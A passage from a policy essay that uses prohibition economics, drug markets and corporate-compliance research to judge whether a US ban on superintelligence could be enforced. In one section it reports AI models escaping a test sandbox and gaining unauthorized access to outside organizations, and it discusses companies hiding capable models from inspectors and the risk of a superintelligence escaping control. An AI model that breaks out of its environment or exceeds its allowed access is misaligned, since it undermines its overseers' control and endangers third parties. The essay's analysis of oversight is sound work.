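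Sellers also lose economies of scale. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, explain that dealers dilute and package drugs by hand because the police might find the simple machines that could do it for a fraction of the cost. They keep their stocks small for the same reason. The accounts of one Chicago gang in the 1990s imply that each street seller made about two sales a day. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price.

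Caulkins and Reuter break down the retail price of cocaine in 1990 roughly as follows.

| What the customer paid for | Share of the price |
|---|---|
| The cocaine itself, bought wholesale in Colombia | 1% |
| Smuggling it into the United States | 12% |
| The working time of dealers and their employees | 16% |
| Replacing seized drugs and property | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | 2% |
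| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |

The share for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the market was near its peak, so it may be too high for other places and times.

Illegal sellers also save money because they pay no tax on their sales and ignore rules about safety, wages and pollution. The economist Jeffrey Miron estimates in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003) that these taxes and rules roughly double the price of legal goods. A ban therefore raises prices by less than the dangers of illegal selling alone would suggest.

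How much less people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount they buy when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant −0.5, tripling the price multiplies consumption by 3^−0.5, or 0.58, which is a fall of 42%. Other combinations give these falls:

| Price rises to | Elasticity −0.2 | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old price | 13% | 29% | 50% |
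| 3 times | 20% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 times | 28% | 55% | 80% |

In the example with the tripled price, customers buy 42% less but spend 73% more, so criminals could take in more money than the legal industry did. A rich black market is therefore poor evidence that a ban has failed to reduce the activity.

The formula also leaves out people who stop because they respect the law, or because they don't know where to find a seller.

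### How much less Americans drank

Nobody recorded how much Americans drank during Prohibition. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), inferred it from four things that tend to rise and fall with drinking: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how each related to consumption in years with reliable sales figures, then used the results to estimate consumption in the years without them.

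"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking in the United States fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60–70%. It was still at about that level just after repeal. Consumption presumably recovered because bootleggers got organised and drinkers learned where to find them. Anyone who judged the ban by its first year or two would have overestimated its lasting effect on consumption.

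The price data are rough. Figures that the economist Clark Warburton collected in 1932 suggest that alcohol cost about three times as much as before Prohibition. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) cites histories that put the increase at five times or more. If a tripled price alone had caused the changes that Miron and Zwiebel found, the price elasticity of demand would have been about −1.1 at the start and −0.4 later. The second figure is easier to believe, because many people probably gave up drinking in the first years for reasons other than price, such as the closing of the saloons.

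Sales figures after repeal also suggest a large effect. According to Jacks and colleagues, apparent consumption per person in 1934 was 37% of its 1910 peak. It was still only 58% in 1939 and did not pass the old peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably misses bootleg liquor, which may be why it is lower than Miron and Zwiebel's estimate. The Depression had also left people with less to spend. But cigarette consumption per person fell only about 15% between 1929 and 1933, so poverty seems unlikely to explain most of the drop in drinking.

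#### The cirrhosis problem

Cirrhosis deaths used to be the favourite evidence that Prohibition worked, because they were almost 50% lower in the 1920s than in about 1915. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found this comparison seriously flawed, because the death rate had almost reached its low point by 1919. It had been falling slowly since 1908 and quickly since about 1916, and it stopped falling in the year Prohibition began.

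State bans don't explain much of the earlier decline. By 1918, 31 states had passed prohibition laws, but these states were mostly rural, and 52% of Americans lived elsewhere. Some of the laws were also weak. Alabama's, for example, let every citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Dills and Miron estimate that state bans had little effect on the death rate from cirrhosis and that national Prohibition lowered it by 10–20%.

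Drinking may have fallen by more than the 10–20% estimated for cirrhosis, because cirrhosis mostly kills people who have drunk heavily for years, and they may be the last to give up. Federal restrictions during the First World War may also have contributed to the decline before 1920, so a supporter of prohibition could reasonably credit some of that decline to prohibition. Still, the finding weakens any estimate that attributes the whole drop in cirrhosis to the constitutional ban.

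Miron became more sceptical after his work with Zwiebel. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), he concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition might even have increased drinking. He suggested that demand may have been inelastic, that forbidding alcohol may have made it more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much. He found some support for the last explanation, although it is hard to reconcile with a tripled price.

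#### Deaths and murders

Studies of other causes of death are more favorable to Prohibition. *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) found that the laws passed between 1900 and 1920 significantly reduced death rates. The study accounted for when enforcement began and for dry counties in states without a ban. But Jacks and colleagues found substantial errors in the data on dry counties that Law and Marks used. In the few states they checked closely, about three-quarters of the entries were wrong. Ohio, for instance, appears as dry after an 1883 referendum that the courts threw out.

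In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), Jacks and colleagues study repeal, which came at different times in different places because many states let counties and cities vote to stay dry. They found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol again and by 4.7% in neighbouring counties that did not, and they attribute nearly 27,000 infant deaths to repeal. The increase in neighbouring counties suggests that a local ban protects people poorly when they can buy the product across the county line. Critics have much the same worry about a national ban on superintelligence.

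Repeal also saved lives, because legal drinks were less likely to be poisonous. Industrial alcohol had remained legal, and bootleggers were redistilling it, so in the mid-1920s the federal government required manufacturers to add more methanol, a poison that redistilling could hardly remove. Older estimates of the deaths from poisoned alcohol range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. Jacks and colleagues found that deaths from accidents not involving cars, a category that includes poisoning, fell by 11.6% in cities that allowed alcohol again, which implies about 3,300 fewer deaths a year. They still think repeal was probably bad for public health in the short run because of the infant deaths.

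The evidence on murder is mixed. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) found that state bans reduced city homicides at first but had no measurable effect after three years of enforcement. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron, 1999) linked tougher enforcement to more homicides. *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence* (Owens, 2014) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Fights between dealers mostly kill people in their twenties, while drunken violence kills people of all ages. The ages of murder victims shifted as one would expect if Prohibition led to more killings in dealers' fights and fewer in drunken violence.

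Prohibition probably reduced drinking in America. Miron and Zwiebel's estimates suggest a fall of perhaps a third in its later years, while the cirrhosis figures suggest a smaller one. Even a fall of a third would be consistent with an enormous illegal trade.

### Cocaine, heroin and cannabis

Prohibition may not explain the whole markup on cocaine, though people often assume it does. Miron points out that legal goods can have large markups too. Cocaine sold on American streets for 262 times the price in Peru of the coca leaf used to make it, while an espresso sold for up to 148 times the price farmers got for the beans. If legal cocaine had a markup like espresso's, the illegal price would be only about twice the legal one. By the same comparison, illegal heroin costs about six times as much as legal heroin would.

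Miron also compared street prices with those of drugs that American companies sell legally for medicine and research. Cocaine cost about the same in both markets, but a single company made all the legal American supply in bulk and charged about 5.7 times as much as European manufacturers. After adjusting for this, Miron put the street price at four times the competitive price. A similar calculation for heroin, which required several more assumptions, gave 19 times. Miron's final ranges are 2 to 4 times for cocaine and 6 to 19 times for heroin, compared with earlier estimates of 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin.

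These ranges depend heavily on what a legal market would look like. Plain cocaine powder sold at a pharmacy would probably have a lower markup than coffee sold at a coffee bar. Governments would also probably put special taxes on legal drugs, which would narrow the gap between legal and illegal prices.

Drug users seem to respond to prices. *The Demand for Illicit Drugs*, which linked police price data to a survey of nearly 50,000 Americans, estimated that a 1% rise in the price of heroin reduces the number of people who use it by 0.8–0.9%. Addicts who keep using may cut their consumption by a larger or smaller percentage.

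Tougher enforcement, however, has not raised prices as the risks-and-prices model predicts. The price of cocaine fell by three-quarters between 1985 and 2005, even though Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold. Falling demand and the efficiency of a larger, more experienced industry may explain part of the fall in price. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a ban with modest enforcement keeps prices much higher than they would be in a legal market, and that harsher enforcement adds little once a mass market exists.

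Several governments have legalized cannabis sales, which allows a direct test of how prohibition affects prices. Washington state's first legal shops opened in 2014, and the average price more than halved within about three years as growers expanded, though part of that fall came from the end of an early shortage. In Canada, legal cannabis at first cost considerably more than illegal cannabis because legal sellers had to pay taxes and follow strict rules on testing and packaging. Both results fit the theory, since legal growers can use large, efficient farms, but illegal growers avoid costs that may matter just as much at the start.

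### Why bootleggers prefer whiskey

Some economists argue that prohibition makes alcohol and drugs stronger, a claim known as the Iron Law of Prohibition. Suppose legal beer costs $1 a litre and whiskey, which is eight times as strong, costs $8, so that a given amount of alcohol costs the same in either drink. If hiding and smuggling add $4 to the cost of every litre, beer rises to $5 and whiskey to $12, and the same amount of alcohol costs more than three times as much in beer as in whiskey. This gives smugglers a reason to carry whiskey and drinkers a reason to buy it.

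Mark Thornton made this argument about Prohibition in 1991 for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He used prices collected by Irving Fisher, an economist who supported the ban. Beer went up by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and other spirits by 270%, so beer more than doubled in price relative to spirits other than brandy. Thornton says Americans drank more spirits in absolute terms than before Prohibition. If total alcohol consumption also fell, beer must have lost most of its market.

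The price data are good evidence for the Iron Law in the case of alcohol, but its effect is less clear for other drugs. Fentanyl has replaced heroin in much of North America, which fits the Iron Law because a very small package contains many doses. Fentanyl is also much cheaper to make, though, because it doesn't require poppies. Sales of concentrated cannabis have grown in legal shops, where nobody needs to hide it, so customers may want stronger products even without prohibition.

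An AI ban could have a similar effect on methods. If inspectors looked for large data centres, anyone evading the ban would have a strong reason to find algorithms that need few chips. But a secret laboratory would have to discover those algorithms, whereas bootleggers already knew how to make whiskey.

### Many small sales or one success

Under a superintelligence ban, AI developers should in some respects be easier to suppress than bootleggers were. A drug trade can survive as thousands of dealers who each make a few sales a day, but frontier AI comes from a handful of companies with enormous fixed costs. A company that has to split its work into small hidden pieces may be unable to do it at all, and paying staff more for the risk of prison would not solve that problem.

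Raw materials also matter more for AI than for drugs. Reuter and Kleiman thought that putting drug importers at greater risk would barely affect street prices, because most of the cost is added after import. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. If the border price rises by half and dealers simply pass on the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5%. It would rise by 50% if each dealer charged a fixed percentage markup, and it isn't clear from the evidence which is closer to the truth. Chips make up a large share of the cost of a frontier AI project, so making them scarce or expensive should hurt a covert developer much more than destroying coca fields hurts a cocaine dealer, even if some chips are smuggled.

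Timing may also help. Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking an existing one. A new market may need a minimum size before buyers and sellers can easily find each other, and enforcement can keep it below that size. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban now would be preventive, although a mass market for less capable AI already exists and pays for much of the research. Caulkins and Reuter admit that their claim is hard to test, because if a drug never became popular, nobody can be sure that enforcement was the reason.

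The comparison is weakest for governments. Most of the extra cost in the cocaine table comes from the risk of prison, violence, seizure and getting caught at the border. A government running a secret project does not arrest its own scientists or confiscate their equipment, and it does not need to launder money. It still has to pay to hide the project from foreigners, but it may be willing to pay almost anything if it believes its country's survival depends on superintelligence. Its demand would then be highly inelastic. Few of the people who faced higher whiskey prices under Prohibition had a comparable reason to pay them.

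The harms also differ. If Americans drink 70% less, they should have far fewer accidents and cases of liver disease, even if millions still drink. But a single superintelligence that escaped human control could do its damage no matter how many other projects the ban had stopped.

The table below uses invented figures to show how much this matters. It assumes that ten open projects each have a 10% chance of building superintelligence in any year, independently of one another, and that a ban cuts their number to three.

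| Projects | Chance that at least one succeeds within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open projects, each with a 10% chance a year | 65% | More than 99% |
| Three secret projects, each still with a 10% chance | 27% | 79% |
| Three secret projects, each with a 2% chance | 6% | 26% |
| Two with a 2% chance and one state project with a 10% chance | 14% | 52% |

Cutting the number of projects by 70% reduces the five-year chance of success by only about a fifth if the remaining projects work as well as before. The ban reduces that chance much more if secrecy also makes them much less effective, but a single well-supplied state project would reverse much of this further reduction. Real projects would not be independent. If all of them were stuck on the same unsolved problem, going from ten projects to three would make less difference.

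Delay can still be valuable if researchers use the extra years to learn how to control superintelligence, or if governments use them to agree on inspections. On these assumptions, the average wait for the first success rises from about a year and a half with ten open projects to 17 years with three severely hampered ones, or about seven years if one of the three is the state project.

The poisoned liquor of the 1920s is a reason to worry about who would still be working on superintelligence during the delay. Bootleggers escaped the rules that made legal drinks safe, and their customers could not tell what was in the bottle. A secret AI laboratory would also escape outside safety checks, and a mistake there could harm people who had never heard of it.

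## Large companies under laws that are hard to enforce

A few companies do most of the world's frontier AI work, so much of a ban's effect would depend on whether they obeyed it. Economists usually predict whether a company will obey a law by comparing what it would gain from breaking the law with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

The penalties in Sanders and Casar's bill are unusually severe. Its "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and end its business permanently (MeriTalk, 2026). According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies could also lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison,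 as could individuals acting on their own. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so prosecutors might not have to prove that an executive set out to build a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary does not list a ban on working in the industry.

If a company is worth $1.4 trillion and a secret violation carries a 1% chance of dissolution, the expected loss is $14 billion. For an executive, a 1% chance of 20 years in prison is an expected sentence of 73 days, though most people would fear the 20 years more than that average suggests.

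### Why firms obey when inspectors seldom come

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington noted that American pollution regulators rarely inspected factories and rarely fined the violators they found, yet most factories seemed to comply most of the time.

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms by their record. Firms in good standing get few inspections and light punishment. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a target group, which gets frequent inspections and heavier fines. The firm can leave that group only after inspectors find it complying.

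Suppose complying costs a firm $10 million a year. Inspectors visit each firm in the ordinary group one year in ten and move violators to the target group without fining them. They visit each firm in the target group every other year on average and fine violators $15 million. The expected fine in the target group is $7.5 million a year, less than the cost of complying, so a firm that thought only about this year would always cheat.

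Now suppose each clean inspection gives a firm a one-in-five chance of leaving the target group. A firm that always cheats eventually gets stuck there and pays $7.5 million a year on average. A firm that complies only while in the target group spends half its time there, so it complies half the time. Its average cost is $5 million a year, none of it in fines.

This method works because the regulator deals with the same firm repeatedly. A company secretly building a superintelligence might need to evade detection only once, so the method is better suited to the bill's lesser rules. For example, if the new department caught a laboratory hiding a dangerous capability, officials could inspect the laboratory every month from then on.

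Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubted that firms' compliance was much of a puzzle. In Norway they found many minor violations but few serious ones, and regulators credibly threatened harsh punishment for serious offences. If other countries are similar, firms mostly obey the rules that carry harsh punishments.

Reputation is another possible explanation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misreporting their finances lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Investors and customers seem to punish companies much more for cheating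 them than for harming strangers.

A secret superintelligence project would mainly endanger strangers. A publicly traded company running one would also be hiding a risk of dissolution from its shareholders, who could sue. Anthropic became publicly traded when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

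American lawyers may not knowingly help a client commit a crime, so a chief executive can't easily ask the company's legal department to plan a secret violation. But the chief executive can ask it for a narrow reading of the law, which may be just as useful.

### What companies do when cheating is hard to detect

*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a 2014 systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, found little consistent evidence that laws or punishment deter companies on their own. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, had the clearest effect. Presumably few of the companies studied faced a penalty as drastic as dissolution, but the review still suggests that regular visits to laboratories by officials would achieve more than a severe penalty on paper.

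*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a 2024 paper by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and that roughly 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year. The estimates are based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its clients had to find new auditors. The extra scrutiny exposed misconduct that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

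Both sides can use these figures. Around 90% of large companies apparently don't commit securities fraud in a given year, even though most of those that do aren't caught. But a superintelligence ban might fail if a single company cheated. If five frontier developers each had an independent 10% chance of cheating in a year, the chance that at least one cheated would be 41%. Fraud is only a rough guide, since companies often commit it to hide bad results, and building a superintelligence takes much more than falsifying accounts.

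Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for about seven years, even though it had the usual reasons to obey the law. Software in its diesel cars recognised an official test and made the engine run more cleanly during the test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they tested cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen gave regulators evasive answers for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015. In 2017 it agreed to pay the United States $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

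Volkswagen passed the official emissions test because its engineers knew how the test was run. An AI company could similarly show inspectors a weaker model than the one its researchers use.

Smaller penalties can produce a different kind of failure. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish a summary, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify.

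In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible agency had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The law was therefore hard to enforce partly because the agency did not look very carefully, and a better-funded regulator could correct that.

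### How AI companies have behaved so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Large developers must publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is proportional to a 71-cent fine for someone worth $1 million.

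SB 53 holds companies to policies they write themselves. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's published policy required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

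The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission's power to fine them began only a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed a voluntary code on how to comply, which shows willingness but is little evidence of what happens inside their laboratories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

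Companies have a mixed record of keeping promises that have no legal force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't disclose. If their security was weak, a covert project could avoid much of the work of developing a model by stealing one.

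Companies have also promised to stop if their technology became too dangerous. When Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026, it complained that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words", MeriTalk reports. That criticism now looks too harsh, because two companies have delayed work without any law requiring it. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model.

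But neither company has stopped altogether. UA.News reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models. They have shown that they will accept a delay of weeks or months, which is a much smaller concession than giving up superintelligence permanently.

Even a company that wanted to comply could break a ban by accident. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests. A developer that can misjudge what its models are doing this badly might not realise that one had crossed a legal threshold. Threatening executives with prison may make them more careful, but it can't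 deter a violation they don't know about.

### When breaking the ban would pay

Suppose superintelligence would be worth another $5 trillion to the $1.4 trillion company described earlier, and a secret project has a 10% chance of succeeding if nobody finds it. If the chance of detection is 1%, the expected gain is $495 billion, leaving out the hidden costs of secrecy, and the expected loss from being caught is $14 billion. The chance of detection would have to be about 26% to deter the company.

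A failing company has less to lose, because dissolution can't take more from shareholders than the company is worth. If the company were worth only $50 billion, detection would have to be 91% likely to deter it. Prison would be a better deterrent here, since executives at a nearly bankrupt company value their freedom as much as anyone else.

A company that broke the ban might never collect the $5 trillion prize, however, because it couldn't openly sell an illegal product. It would have to use the system secretly, perhaps to trade shares, or hope that the government would legalize it once it existed. If neither seemed likely to work, the company would lose most of its commercial reason to cheat, unless it expected the system to make it too powerful to punish.

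#### Protection by the government

American phone companies have learned that breaking the law at a president's request can be safe. After the attacks of September 2001, AT&T and others helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without court orders, though Qwest reportedly refused to take part without proper legal authority. Customers sued, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies that had helped retroactive immunity. A president can also pardon people convicted of federal crimes, which would weaken the threat of the bill's prison sentences if the White House wanted the project to continue.

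Even a hostile government might not carry out a threat to dissolve a large company. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm, which had about 28,000 American employees, collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later. Federal prosecutors have since settled many cases against large companies without seeking a conviction.

If executives expect the same treatment, the penalty shrinks. Suppose they think a company caught violating the ban has a 10% chance of being dissolved and would otherwise pay a $20 billion fine. At a 1% chance of detection, the expected loss is about $1.6 billion, compared with $14 billion if dissolution were certain.

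#### A definition that lawyers can argue about

Kunal Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that the bill's definition of superintelligence would make it hard for a company's lawyers to tell engineers what they could legally train. His example is self-improvement, which the bill treats as a warning sign. Software that automatically searches for better training settings is a weak form of self-improvement, and a program that writes and runs its own tests is a stronger one.

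Vague wording could make a cautious company stop well short of what the law bans. It could also help a determined company, which would need only a respectable legal opinion that its system was still worse than people at enough tasks. American courts sometimes strike down criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand, so executives might expect to win even if charged. The bill's temporary pause is clearer because it uses a measurable threshold of 10^25 training operations, but anyone could design a system to stay just below it.

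### Informants, auditors and lenders

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator, 7%.

Money seems to encourage informants. In health care, where insiders can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, that person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given very different duties as a result.

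A large secret project should be vulnerable to informants, though less so than if colleagues decided independently whether to report it. If 200 people know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With only 20 people, it is 18%. Volkswagen's engineers, however, kept the software secret for years. An employee defied his managers and told Californian officials about it only in August 2015, when regulators were already close to the truth.

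AI researchers have another reason to keep quiet, since many own shares in their employers. If reporting a violation led to the company's dissolution, the person who reported it and their friends there would lose the savings they held in its shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. A reward paid out of forfeited assets could offset some of these losses, and people who think the work is immoral may not need one.

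Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report something illegal, so they may not cover someone who reports dangerous but lawful conduct. To get around this, Anthropic proposed in 2025 making it illegal for a laboratory to lie about following its own safety framework. SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development* explains that existing protections would then cover anyone who exposed the lie. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers might attract enough votes in the new Congress to survive a veto. He also wants committees to question employees under oath about which models their companies are training and how much computing power they use. Those questions would be just as useful under a ban.

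Auditors and lenders are less likely to find a secret project. An auditor could see that a company had spent $10 billion on chips, but not what it had trained on them. Banks that finance data centres have more reason to ask, since loan contracts commonly require borrowers to obey the law and let the lender demand its money back if they don't. The banks could insist on independent inspections before lending, but a company with enough cash of its own would not have to agree.

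### Moving abroad or working for the state

In 2006 Congress made it illegal for gambling companies to accept payments for unlawful online bets. PartyGaming, which was listed on the London Stock Exchange, left the American market immediately, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars, a private company on the Isle of Man, argued that the law did not cover poker. It stayed and gained many of its rivals' former customers.

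In 2011 American prosecutors charged the founder of PokerStars and several others, alleging that they had disguised gambling payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars agreed to pay $731 million the next year without admitting wrongdoing. In 2014 a Canadian company bought PokerStars' parent company for $4.9 billion. Critics of an unverifiable ban predict this outcome, in which the most exposed firm obeys and a private, foreign firm profits from the first firm's absence.

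Moving abroad would be harder for an AI company than for a poker site. A poker site needs some servers and a way to take payments, whereas a frontier developer needs data centres that cost billions and chips that the United States can refuse to export. If the company kept American customers or investors, American courts would also have plenty to seize. Moving would be most practical if a rich foreign government supplied the chips and protection, but the company would then be close to becoming a state project.

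Companies could also continue restricted work at home as government contractors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly on weapons-grade material and the plants that made it, but private companies could still do the work under contract. Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and General Electric took over the plutonium works at Hanford.

Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports speculation that AI companies already want to replace private investment with a government-funded “Manhattan Project II”. The critics who suggest this offer no evidence. But if a ban left the Pentagon free to build superintelligence, the companies would have the staff and data centres it needed, and their executives could be safer from prosecution working for it than continuing on their own. The work would then slow less than one would guess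 from the drop in private projects, and it would become more secret.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies called for common limits on AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as public release, submit to outside tests, and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, and could not keep making models more capable without matching improvements in safety.

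InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's main argument for a law is that a single company going back on its promises is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic plans to try out a voluntary waiting period, but it would last only 14 days. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors did not would give them a three-month advantage.

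A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anews reports that they argued common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

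Both companies seem to have preferences something like those in an assurance game, in which each player would prefer restraint if it could trust the others. That would help a ban, because companies that want their rivals to obey have a reason to watch them and report suspicious behaviour. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same suppliers, so they may hear about a secret project before officials do.

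Self-interest could also explain the proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had already sent to members of Congress. It would protect whistleblowers and require regular outside evaluations. But the government could block a model only if the model threatened a disaster in the near future that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Officials would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would override some state AI laws, while Amodei's November proposal would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

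The companies' preferred penalties are also much milder than dissolution. In June Anthropic suggested civil penalties based on a company's global revenue, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic propune reguli mai stricte pentru modelele avansate de inteligență artificială*. Such a penalty could badly hurt a profitable company, but a start-up with a promising secret project and no sales would owe almost nothing.

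Neither company asked for a ban. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was “both infeasible and undesirable”, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply: “Blog posts are nice. Laws are better.” If Casar's bill passed, Anthropic would have to obey a law whose central aim its chief executive rejects, and it would have less reason to comply if it believed a Chinese laboratory was continuing development.

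## Scientists asked to do banned or stigmatized work

A secret superintelligence project would need researchers as well as chips, and many supporters of a ban expect it to struggle to hire them. According to *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, outlawing the publication of clever new AI algorithms would deter “perhaps 99.9 percent of people” and nearly all companies. The page gives no data for the figure.

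Small changes in that percentage greatly affect how many researchers remain. Scher put the number of people who can do frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands. If there are 10,000, ten remain when 99.9% refuse and 500 remain when 95% refuse. DeepSeek reportedly had only about 200 employees when it released its R1 model in January 2025. To keep a project below that size, a ban would have to deter more than 98% of the 10,000. A lower rate of refusal could still slow the project if the best researchers were among those who refused.

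### Reasons to refuse and to accept

A researcher might refuse to work on superintelligence because it troubles their conscience, could hurt their career, could get them prosecuted, or would keep them from publishing openly. A ban would strengthen all four reasons, but a government running a secret project could offset much of that effect.

| Reason to refuse | What a ban would add | What a government could do about it |
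|---|---|---|
| Conscience | An official judgement that the work is dangerous | Tell recruits that an enemy is already doing it |
| Career | Work that nobody can put on a CV, and colleagues who disapprove | Guarantee jobs and pensions |
| Fear of prosecution | Prison sentences | Promise immunity, or exempt the project from the law |
| Loss of open publication | No legal way to publish | Circulate papers in secret, though outsiders would never see them |

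Scientists who accept such work do so mainly out of patriotism, for pay, under coercion, or because they believe the enemy is doing the same thing. A state can use all four motives, while a private project could offer good pay but would find it hard to use the others. Saddam Hussein, for instance, recruited the head of his nuclear programme from one of his own prisons. A ban therefore seems much more likely to leave a company's secret project short of staff than a government's.

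### What AI researchers say they would do

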